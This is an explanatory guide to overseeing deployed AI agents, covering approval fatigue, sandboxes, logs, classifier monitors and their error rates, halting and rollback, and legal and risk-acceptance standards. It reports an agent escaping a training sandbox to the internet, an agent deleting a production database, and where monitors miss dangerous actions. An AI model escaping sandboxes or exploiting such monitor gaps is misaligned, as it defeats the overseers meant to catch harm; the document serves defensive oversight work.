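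The testers were not working on their own projects and knew they were being evaluated. They may have cared less about the outcome than an engineer whose own database was at risk, or been more attentive than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative to these requests. Even so, a deployer can hardly assume that a reviewer will catch most dangerous commands.

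### Override rate and response time

To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA suggests measuring the share of an agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change (the override rate) and how long reviewers take to decide (the response time). A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent is rarely wrong.

Suppose the retailer's employees review 6,000 refunds above $100 in a year and reject 60, all correctly. The override rate is 1% whether the agent proposed 60 wrong refunds and the employees caught them all, or it proposed 600 and they missed nine out of ten.

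The retailer can distinguish these cases by having someone re-examine a random sample of approved refunds. If 10 out of 500 are wrong, about 119 of all 5,940 approved refunds are probably wrong. That would mean the employees caught 60 out of about 179 wrong refunds, or roughly a third.

A faster method is to plant wrong proposals, with payment disabled, among the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. The planted cases should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because catching an obvious error, such as a $90,000 refund, doesn't show that reviewers would catch less obvious ones.

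Response times also need to be interpreted according to the request. An employee who approves a disputed $400 refund in four seconds can't have read the email and checked the photograph, but four seconds may be enough for a cancelled order that never left the warehouse. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues', but if nearly everyone on a team approves requests without reading them, the outlier may be the only person who does read them.

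### Fewer approvals in better places

If constant requests exhaust reviewers, a deployer can let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and require approval only for actions that would affect something outside it. According to IMDA, GovTech tried to reduce the burden on approvers after the first phase of its coding-agent release by letting users choose sandboxes built into the operating system, where agents can run some commands without approval.

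The experiment with testers supports this approach. Even early in a session, the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so seeing fewer requests does not make people good reviewers. The sandbox provides most of the protection, because an agent that deletes everything in a disposable copy of a project has done little harm. Reviewers can then concentrate on the few actions that leave the sandbox, such as releasing code to customers.

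People also seem more willing to disagree with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Users may reject some plans because they dislike them rather than because the plans are unsafe, but reviewing a plan still lets them correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

Experienced users often watch the agent rather than approve each step. They let Claude Code work alone for longer but interrupt it more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. A reader's notes on the same study, jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, report that automatic approval rises from 20% to more than 40% with experience, and the interruption rate from 5% to about 9%. This supervision requires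 someone to be present, so it doesn't cover an agent that runs unattended overnight.

Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and access to a network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Sandboxes also don't suit an agent whose whole job is to affect the outside world. The retailer can't put refunds in a sandbox, so it has to decide which ones need approval based on the amount, recipient and type of claim.

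### Logs and alerts

IMDA recommends giving priority to logging high-risk activities, such as financial transactions and changes to database records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want to record much more, including prompts, tool calls, memory use, decisions and permission changes. They acknowledge that these logs can be huge and repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to find.

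A practical compromise is to keep a full record of each action that changes something and a shorter record of the rest. For each refund, the retailer could store the customer's email, the order details the agent received, the exact payment request, the payment provider's reply and the name of anyone who approved it. It should also record the versions of the model and instructions, so an investigator can check whether errors began after an update.

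The log should include blocked actions, as Terminal 3's payroll log does. Ten rejected payments in a row lose no money but may be the first sign that somebody has hijacked the agent. The agencies advise against giving agents write access to logs, and IMDA says nobody should be able to delete the records of failures. Because the log also contains customers' personal data, the retailer has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

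Software can then raise an alert in two ways. A threshold alert responds to a fixed condition, such as any attempt at unauthorised access or more than 60 refunds in an hour. The refund limit would detect an agent stuck in a loop, but not a thief who takes one refund every hour. An anomaly alert responds to a departure from the usual pattern, such as when refunds for one type of lamp suddenly triple. That might indicate fraud, or the lamps might be faulty.

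False alarms can outnumber real ones. The refund agent handles 10,000 cases a month, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary cases would produce about 100 false alarms a month. If it also catches two real problems, only about 2% of its alerts are real, and employees may start dismissing alerts as quickly as they approve requests.

The response to an alert or failure should depend on the likely harm. IMDA suggests leaving low-priority alerts for a scheduled review, while a high-priority alert might pause the agent for human review. For a catastrophic failure, the deployer may need to terminate the agent and switch to a fallback.

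### Models that watch other models

A second model can review far more actions than a person can. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most permission requests. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without its review, while shell commands and other riskier actions need its approval. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that it judges what the agent does rather than how the agent justifies it.

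When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if there is nobody to ask.

The classifier works in two stages, and Anthropic published error rates for both:

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
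| Fast filter, then slower review of what it flags | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower review cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

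Anthropic later reported that the newer classifier did better, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers. The company made auto mode the default for many users in August, but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production.

A monitor that examines one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Opening a customer list, compressing it and uploading a file may each look routine, but together they could be a data leak. OpenAI built a monitor that reviews an agent's whole run. It can pause the run and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

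Monitoring can also combine several models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that begins with probes of a model's activations. The system then adds a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation before humans respond.

### Stopping an agent in time

The damage an agent does before it stops depends on how long people or software take to notice the problem, decide to intervene and carry out the halt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safeguard that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the central system behind this safeguard, also called Control Room, covers the company's research workloads, including runs that train and evaluate agents. If the system itself fails, model output stops too.

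Two months earlier, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). That time isn't directly comparable to the 35 seconds, which start only once someone has decided to intervene.

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a halt that takes 35 seconds would not have stopped it, even if someone had ordered the halt as the deletion began. Halting is more useful when damage builds up over time. Suppose the refund agent starts sending $100 to the wrong customer every second. The table shows the loss with and without a $5,000 cap on total daily refunds.

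| Time until the agent stops | Loss without a daily cap | Loss with a daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| 30 minutes | $180,000 | $5,000 |
| 2.5 hours | $900,000 | $5,000 |

Software can stop an agent without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The retailer could similarly suspend its agent whenever it tries to pay an account that doesn't match the original purchase. A mistaken one-hour suspension would delay a few dozen refunds, which is a minor harm compared with a theft. Suspending an agent that people rely on every minute would do more harm, so its deployer would need a fallback ready before using automatic halts.

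Stopping the model's output doesn't necessarily stop work it has already started. A database may still be running the last command, and a payment may be waiting in a queue. Staff also have to cancel pending jobs, stop any sub-agents and revoke the agent's credentials. Some services accept a token until it expires, even after an administrator has revoked it, which is another reason to use short-lived tokens. If the agent could read other passwords or tokens, staff should replace those as well, because revoking the agent's own credentials doesn't disable them.

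### Repairing the damage

Rolling back can mean restoring the agent or the data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one known to behave well. The retailer would need to restore the previous model, instructions, tools and case notes together. This would prevent further errors if one of those had caused the problem, but it wouldn't bring back deleted orders.

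Restoring data from a backup can undo legitimate work. If the agent damages the order database at 3 p.m. and the latest backup is from midnight, restoring that backup also erases 15 hours of genuine orders. More frequent backups reduce this loss, as does a separate record of every change, which lets staff rebuild the database up to the moment before the error. Emails and completed payments are outside the database, so staff have to correct or recover them one by one.

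An agent must not be able to delete the backups along with the original data. The retailer can keep a copy in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't read, and set the storage so that nobody can delete it for, say, 90 days. The length of that period matters because some errors go unnoticed for weeks. If the agent has been saving wrong addresses for 40 days and the retailer keeps backups for 30, every backup contains errors.

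A backup that nobody has restored may turn out to be incomplete or unreadable. The agencies recommend testing incident response procedures before an incident. For example, the retailer could destroy a copy of its order database without warning the team on duty, then measure how long they take to notice, halt the agent and restore the data. It would also learn whether anyone on duty at night has the authority to stop the agent and knows how.

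Staff should preserve the logs and a copy of the agent's memory before restoring anything, because a rollback can erase evidence of what went wrong. The agencies suggest investigating the incident with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a companion to STPA for finding faults across the whole system rather than a single cause.

### How layers combine

Deployers usually combine several of these controls, expecting one to catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

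Chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful actions and a human reviewer misses 20%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the filter lets 100 through. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the filter's, the reviewer misses 20 of those, or 2% of the total. If the reviewer misses every action the filter missed, all 100 get through, or 10%, and the reviewer adds no protection.

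Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check, because the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic's published totals give these results:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In total, 110 commands, or 10.4%, got past both the testers and the classifier, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were less effective on the commands where a second check would have helped most. The 5% figure is based on only six commands, so the true overlap in their errors is uncertain. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

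In practice the overlap could be worse, because these testers didn't rely on the classifier. A reviewer who knows that a filter has already passed an action may check it less carefully. If that raises the reviewer's miss rate in the first example from 20% to 60%, the two controls together miss 6% of harmful actions instead of 2%. The reviewer still helps, but a risk register that records 2% understates the risk by a factor of three.

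Layers are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence. A second copy of the same model, reading the same summary, will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. The agencies' suggestion to have several agents agree on actions with moderate stakes has this weakness unless the agents use different models or information. The retailer could have a classifier examine the payment request, an employee read the customer's original email, and the finance team compare completed refunds with the warehouse's records the next day.

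A cap on losses works even when every reviewer makes the same mistake. Suppose the filter and the employee review 50 harmful refund requests a year, each for $2,000. If their errors are independent, one request gets through and costs $2,000. If their errors overlap completely, five get through and cost $10,000. With a $100 limit on each refund, the costs fall to $100 and $500, provided that thieves don't split their claims into smaller ones. The limit reduces the loss by 95% however much the errors overlap.

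## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

IMDA tells organisations to judge whether the risk remaining after controls is tolerable, but doesn't say how much risk is tolerable. Each deployer therefore needs its own standard and a person with the authority to apply it.

### Accepting, ignoring, avoiding and transferring a risk

Accepting a risk means that a named person with authority over the affected work considers what could still go wrong and decides to let the agent run anyway, on stated conditions and until a stated date. An organisation that ignores a risk is exposed to the same harm, but nobody has decided that the benefit is worth it. At PocketOS, for example, a token for managing web domains could also delete the production database, and apparently nobody had decided to accept that risk. If someone had been required to approve the token, they would have had a reason to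 check what it could do.

People can accept only the risks they know about. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use only components whose risks the system's owner fully understands and accepts. An agent from a vendor that discloses little may not meet that condition, however well it performs.

Avoiding a risk means not using an agent for the task, or for the most dangerous part of it. Dayos does not let its IT agent handle production deployments or security changes. It says it will reconsider some of these restrictions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have been shown to work in practice. Until then, that work still carries the risk of human error.

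Transferring a risk means another party agrees to pay for some of the loss, usually through insurance or a contract. The harm remains just as likely. If a hospital's agent sends a patient's records to a stranger, an insurer may cover the hospital's costs, but the stranger still has the records.

### An agent with fewer but larger failures

Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk is hardest when an agent makes fewer mistakes than employees but can repeat one mistake thousands of times. In an invented example, a British energy supplier wants an agent to process a million changes to customers' bills each year. Employees get 3,000 of them wrong, each through a separate mistake. The agent would make only 1,000 such mistakes, but the supplier also estimates a 5% chance each year that the agent will misread a new tariff and overcharge all 20,000 customers on it before anyone notices.

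The supplier could add a trial batch, in which the agent bills 1,000 of the customers on a new tariff and employees check 50 of those bills before the agent bills the rest. If the agent has misread the tariff for everyone, all 50 bills will be wrong, and the error will affect only those 1,000 customers.

| Wrong bills | Employees | Agent | Agent with trial batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year without a tariff error | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
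| Year with a tariff error | Not applicable | 21,000 | 2,000 |
| Long-run yearly average | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,050 |

If the agent's misreading affects only one bill in 50, checking a sample of 50 bills will miss it about 36% of the time, though an error that rare would affect only about 400 customers.

### A fixed tolerance

One way to decide is to set limits before anyone sees the agent's results. The supplier's board might allow an average of 3,000 wrong bills a year and a 1% yearly chance that a single error reaches more than 5,000 customers. Without the trial batch, the agent meets the first limit, but its 5% chance of a large error exceeds the second. Adding the trial batch lets it meet both, provided the check misses at most one large error in five.

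A limit set in advance prevents a team from adjusting the standard to suit the agent it has already built. But the numbers are partly arbitrary. In this case, there is no stated reason why the board chose 5,000 customers instead of 2,000. A strict limit can also keep a worse process in place. If the board allowed only 900 wrong bills a year, it would reject the agent and leave employees making 3,000 mistakes. If the limit is loose, a team that has met it has no reason to add even a cheap improvement.

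### Comparison with the people who do the work now

Even without the trial batch, the agent produces fewer wrong bills on average than employees do, 2,000 a year compared with 3,000. In a year with a tariff error, however, it produces seven times as many as the employees do. The supplier has to decide how much that matters.

The HSE (Health and Safety Executive), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, on the grounds that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that each kill one. Wrong bills are far less serious, but a similar argument applies. If 20,000 customers call in the same week, each will wait longer for help, and the supplier may struggle to repay them all quickly.

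There are also reasons to give large errors less weight. An overcharged customer loses the same amount however many others are affected, and the supplier can correct 20,000 identical errors together but may never find some of the employees' scattered mistakes. If the supplier rejects the agent only because of the rare bad year, an average of 1,000 more customers a year will receive a wrong bill.

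The average also depends on the 5% estimate. If the true chance of a tariff error is above 10% a year, employees do better on average, and no practical amount of testing could distinguish 5% from 10%. The trial batch makes the decision much less sensitive to this estimate. As long as the check worked, an agent that misread one tariff every year would produce 2,000 wrong bills a year, still fewer than the employees.

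### Reducing risk so far as is reasonably practicable

The test in British workplace safety law is instead whether an employer has done enough to reduce a risk. The main case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must compare the risk with the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner can refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two and the risk is insignificant by comparison.

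The British test is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must adopt a measure even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. The employer may reject the measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

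Suppose each wrong bill does £50 of harm, made up of £10 of the supplier's staff time and £40 in bank charges and wasted time for the customer. The trial batch prevents an average of 950 wrong bills a year, a benefit of £47,500, and costs £60,000. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the supplier should still adopt it under the gross-disproportion test, because the cost is only about 1.3 times the benefit.

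The supplier could also have employees check every bill. At two minutes a bill and £20 an hour, this would cost about £667,000 a year. If it caught half of the remaining 1,050 errors, the benefit would be about £26,000, so the cost would be roughly 25 times the benefit. HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross, though it allows a higher ratio of cost to benefit for greater risks. A ratio of 25 is probably high enough to justify rejecting this measure.

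HSE ignores whether a particular employer can afford a measure, so a start-up can't use a lack of money to justify weaker protection. When several options pass the test, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

The test has weaknesses as a standard for agents. The law behind it covers health, safety and welfare, so an energy supplier would be choosing to apply it to bills. HSE usually relies on established good practice, which is scarce for a new technology. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* also notes a lack of clear case law defining "reasonably practicable". Most importantly, a deployer could take every proportionate measure and still have a dangerous agent, if the only further controls are extremely expensive.

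The three standards therefore work better together. A fixed limit rules out outcomes the organisation can't tolerate, comparison with employees shows whether the agent is an improvement, and the gross-disproportion test determines which further controls to add. If the estimates are right, the billing agent passes all three with the trial batch. Without the trial batch, the agent exceeds the board's limit on large errors, and the supplier has refused a measure it should have adopted.

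### When other people bear the harm

All these standards can lead to the wrong decision if the organisation counts only its own losses. The energy supplier keeps whatever it saves on wages, while customers bear £40 of the £50 harm from each wrong bill. If the supplier counts only its own £10, the trial batch appears to cost £60,000 and prevent £9,500 of harm, so the cost is more than six times the benefit. A manager could then call the trial batch disproportionate simply because most of the benefit goes to customers.

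The supplier can reply that customers already suffer from employees' mistakes without having agreed to them, and that the agent would reduce those mistakes. This is a good argument for deploying the agent, but it doesn't justify leaving customers' losses out of the calculation. Complaints and bad publicity give the supplier some incentive to protect customers, but not to protect those who never notice an overcharge.

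HSE counts harm to the public in its test, including when a measure moves a risk from one group to another. In its example, a ventilation system protects workers by pumping fumes outside, where the public may breathe them. HSE subtracts the added risk to the public from the benefit to workers. Likewise, if the retailer with the refund agent adopts stricter fraud rules, it should subtract the losses of customers wrongly denied refunds from the money it saves.

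Automatic compensation would change the supplier's incentives. If the supplier paid £40 to every customer it overcharged, without waiting for a complaint, its own costs would include the full £50. It would still have to search for errors that customers hadn't noticed. Compensation works less well for harm that money can't repair, such as a leaked medical record. In those cases, the person deciding needs a separate limit on harm to others, and should hear from somebody who represents the people affected.

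### How far official advice allows deployment

Official advice differs on how much risk a deployer may accept. The last column of this table applies each position to the energy supplier's agent.

| Source | Position | Main reason | Probable result for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Security practices, tests and standards are immature | Do not deploy, because it handles personal data and can affect thousands of people |
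| David C of the NCSC | If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection, it may be a poor use for a language model | Developers may never fully fix prompt injection | Depends on what a customer's message could make the agent do |
| IMDA | Organisations may accept a residual risk they judge tolerable | Some risk always remains, but good management allows confident adoption | May deploy with the trial batch |

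The NCSC is also one of the agencies behind the advice in the first row, so the first two positions aren't independent. David C's test is narrower because it concerns attacks and largely leaves out mistakes an agent makes by itself, such as misreading a tariff.

The agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency until standards mature. That is sensible for a power station, where a failure could endanger people who never chose to rely on the agent. It is harder to apply as a general rule, because almost every useful business agent handles some sensitive data. The agencies acknowledge in their guidance that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which organisations would rarely need if they used agents only for low-risk tasks.

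In one of IMDA's case studies, agents at Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking arm, read clients' tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where the clients' wealth came from. The agents start only when a set workflow calls them, and they don't decide whether to lend money or take on a client. People check the financial information and approve the result. This use seems to conflict with the Five Eyes agencies' advice because the data is sensitive, even though the agents have little power to act. A wrong memo could still mislead a reviewer who trusts it too readily.

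*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), argues that irrational rejection and uncritical acceptance of agents can both be harmful, and that agents can be used to protect personal data. An agent could, for example, remove names from documents before employees read them. The best argument for wider deployment is that refusing an agent can leave people with a worse service. That argument needs evidence about the particular task, such as the billing comparison, and not just evidence of the agent's general ability.

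Companies have become less cautious. Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI* cites a PYMNTS survey of large American firms. The share of chief information officers who blocked meaningful autonomy for agents fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. A change that large in three months may partly reflect who answered or how they understood "meaningful autonomy". The survey measures what companies allowed, so it can't show whether they had assessed the risks.

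### Legal responsibility for an agent's actions

A deployer can accept a risk to its own business, but this doesn't remove its legal obligations. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal, much as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

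The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, but it shows what the regulator expects, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. In a passage relevant to the energy supplier, quoted by the anonymous website Shadow AI Watch, the CMA wants businesses to correct unlawful results quickly, particularly where an agent may deal with many people or with vulnerable consumers.

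Data protection law treats responsibility in a similar way. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that, under the Spanish guidance, the organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes remains legally responsible for the processing the agent carries out. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, also holds organisations responsible for agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems.

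Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* notes that the rule doesn't cover everything agents do, but that Spain's data protection authority wants deployers to assess indirect effects too. Cutting off a customer's electricity would probably fall under Article 22, while correcting a small billing error probably would not. If the billing agent's output automatically causes another system to disconnect a customer, the supplier has to assess both steps together.

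The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) draws practical steps from an ICO report on agents, including updating data protection impact assessments to cover agents' greater autonomy and access, identifying where agents make significant decisions, and offering explanations and meaningful human review. The firm also warns against purpose creep, such as an agent using billing data to choose customers for a marketing campaign.

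### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that corrects energy bills probably wouldn't be unless it also assessed customers' credit.

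In the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable", but there is no numerical threshold. The article calls for eliminating or reducing risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then controlling those that remain, and giving deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The wording of the first step is stricter than the British test, because it refers to technical feasibility and doesn't mention cost.

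These duties fall on the provider, and cover only risks that it can reasonably address through design, development or technical information. A vendor can therefore comply even if its customer gives the agent far too much access. A deployer can also be a provider, because the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds its own recruitment agent could therefore have both sets of duties.

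Deployers' own duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they have to:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
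- tell employees before using a high-risk system at work, and tell people when such a system makes or helps make certain decisions about them.

Deployers can't leave compliance entirely to the vendor, because a vendor can't appoint the deployer's supervisors or tell its employees about the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes the belief that compliance is "the vendor's job" as a common misconception among deployers.

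Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use high-risk systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain, including the groups affected, the specific risks to them, human oversight, and arrangements for complaints. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority. A data protection impact assessment can cover some of the same ground.

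None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to the regulation, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The regulation also amended many other parts of the Act, so deployers should check the consolidated text of Articles 26 and 27 before relying on an older copy.

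The European Union also limited the duties for high-risk systems already in use. A system in service before the relevant date is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore deploy a recruitment agent in November 2027 and avoid the new duties until it significantly changed the agent's design. The company would still have duties under data protection and employment law, and the agent would still pose a risk to applicants.

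Under Article 26, a bank or other financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so it doesn't need a second system. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, the ICO, the CMA and the communications regulator Ofcom published a joint paper on agents on 31 March 2026. TechRound summarises their message as "most existing rules already apply to agents". In the United States, the OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks, but other duties can vary by state, so a deployer has to check the law wherever the people affected live.

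### What contracts and insurance can cover

A vendor contract can let the deployer recover money when an agent fails, but the deployer usually remains responsible to its customers. Suppose the energy supplier's contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, £150,000. If the agent overcharges 20,000 customers, causing each £50 of harm, the total is £1 million, and the supplier can recover at most 15% of it under the contract.

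IMDA recommends contract terms on security, performance and data protection. It also suggests asking vendors to disclose what an agent can do and how it handles data, and to provide limited-permission access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If the vendor refuses, the deployer should reconsider whether the use is within its risk tolerance, and may need to restrict the agent's access or choose another product. Lewis Silkin adds that contracts should specify who handles data breaches and requests from people exercising their data rights.

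The deployer also needs advance notice of changes to the model and the right to leave the contract if a change makes the agent unacceptable. Otherwise, the deployer might keep using a worse agent because it has already paid for two more years.

Vendors are often better placed than customers to build safeguards. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the ICO doubts that leaving governance to end users will work in all cases, so suppliers may have to build in strong controls before deployment. This gives a deployer a good argument when negotiating with a vendor, though a small company may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

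Insurance can turn a rare, large loss into a regular premium, but a policy's wording may not cover an ordinary agent error. For example, a policy that covers hacking might not cover an agent that misreads a tariff while using its permissions correctly. The energy supplier should describe that scenario to its insurer and get a written answer. It should also ask whether the policy covers fines and compensation, and whether 20,000 wrong bills would count as one claim or 20,000. If the supplier has to pay the first £1,000 of each claim, treating each bill as a separate claim would leave it with no payment, because each bill causes only £50 of harm.

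### An inventory, a policy and authority to decide

An organisation can't manage its total risk if it approves agents separately and keeps no central list. Suppose a company has 40 agents, each with a 2% yearly chance of causing a serious incident, and a manager has reasonably accepted each agent's risk. If incidents occur independently, the company has about a 55% chance of at least one in a year. They may not be independent, because shared models or accounts could make several agents fail together.

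The inventory should therefore record each agent's purpose, risk owner, accepted risk, vendor and approval expiry date, as well as the identities and permissions already discussed. IMDA warns that uncontrolled growth in the number of agents can make it hard to trace their origins or manage old and new ones together. An expiry date helps because an agent gets switched off if nobody wants to renew its approval.

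A policy on permitted uses saves employees from deciding each case from scratch. IMDA makes senior leaders responsible for defining these uses and the limits on agents' data access. The energy supplier's policy might allow any team to use an agent that summarises public documents, require an assessment for one that changes bills, and prohibit agents from disconnecting customers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want policies to specify who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.

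The more harm an agent could do, the more senior the person who accepts its risk should be. A team manager might accept an expected loss of up to £10,000 a year and a director up to £200,000, while the board decides on any agent whose single error could reach more than 5,000 customers. Without the board rule, a director could approve the billing agent even if it had no trial batch, because its expected loss would be only £100,000 a year (2,000 wrong bills at £50 each). The policy should also stop a team from splitting one large agent into several small ones to stay below a limit.

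### PwC Singapore's division of responsibilities

PwC Singapore shows how an organisation can divide these responsibilities. According to IMDA, the firm built a system of three agents that drafts research and analysis sections for internal reports. Users choose the sections, and the agents retrieve information, combine it and produce a draft in seconds. Four groups share responsibility:

| Who | Responsibility |
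|---|---|
| Use case owner | Confirms the business need, and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight |
| Technology risk management team | Helps assess risk, security and compliance, and advises on controls |
| AI Factory, PwC's development team | Builds and monitors the system, sets its guardrails and manages model changes |
| End users and subject specialists | Check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it |

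This arrangement separates the people who build the system from the person accountable for its use. It also makes the AI Factory responsible for model changes, which an ordinary user might not notice. The end users have relevant knowledge, and PwC tells them to treat the output as a first draft.

The final check is the weakest part, because automation bias may lead people to approve a polished draft too readily. The Spanish authority lists shifting all responsibility to users or human supervisors as a threat. PwC's stated approach avoids this by keeping the use case owner accountable, but IMDA's account gives no error rates or review times to show how well the checks work.

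The risk team only advises, and the use case owner may want the system because it saves time. This arrangement is probably acceptable for an agent that writes internal drafts, but a deployer whose agent affects the public should give someone outside the business unit the power to refuse approval. At the energy supplier, the billing director could own the risk, and the chief risk officer could block approval if the agent exceeds the board's limits.

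IMDA's account of PwC doesn't name anyone who can withdraw approval. A deployer should assign that power explicitly, and suspending an agent should require less authority than approving it. For example, the billing supervisor on duty could suspend the agent after finding one misread tariff, but only the risk owner could allow it to resume. The supplier shouldn't penalise supervisors for suspensions that prove unnecessary, or the next supervisor may wait for more evidence while the wrong bills go out.
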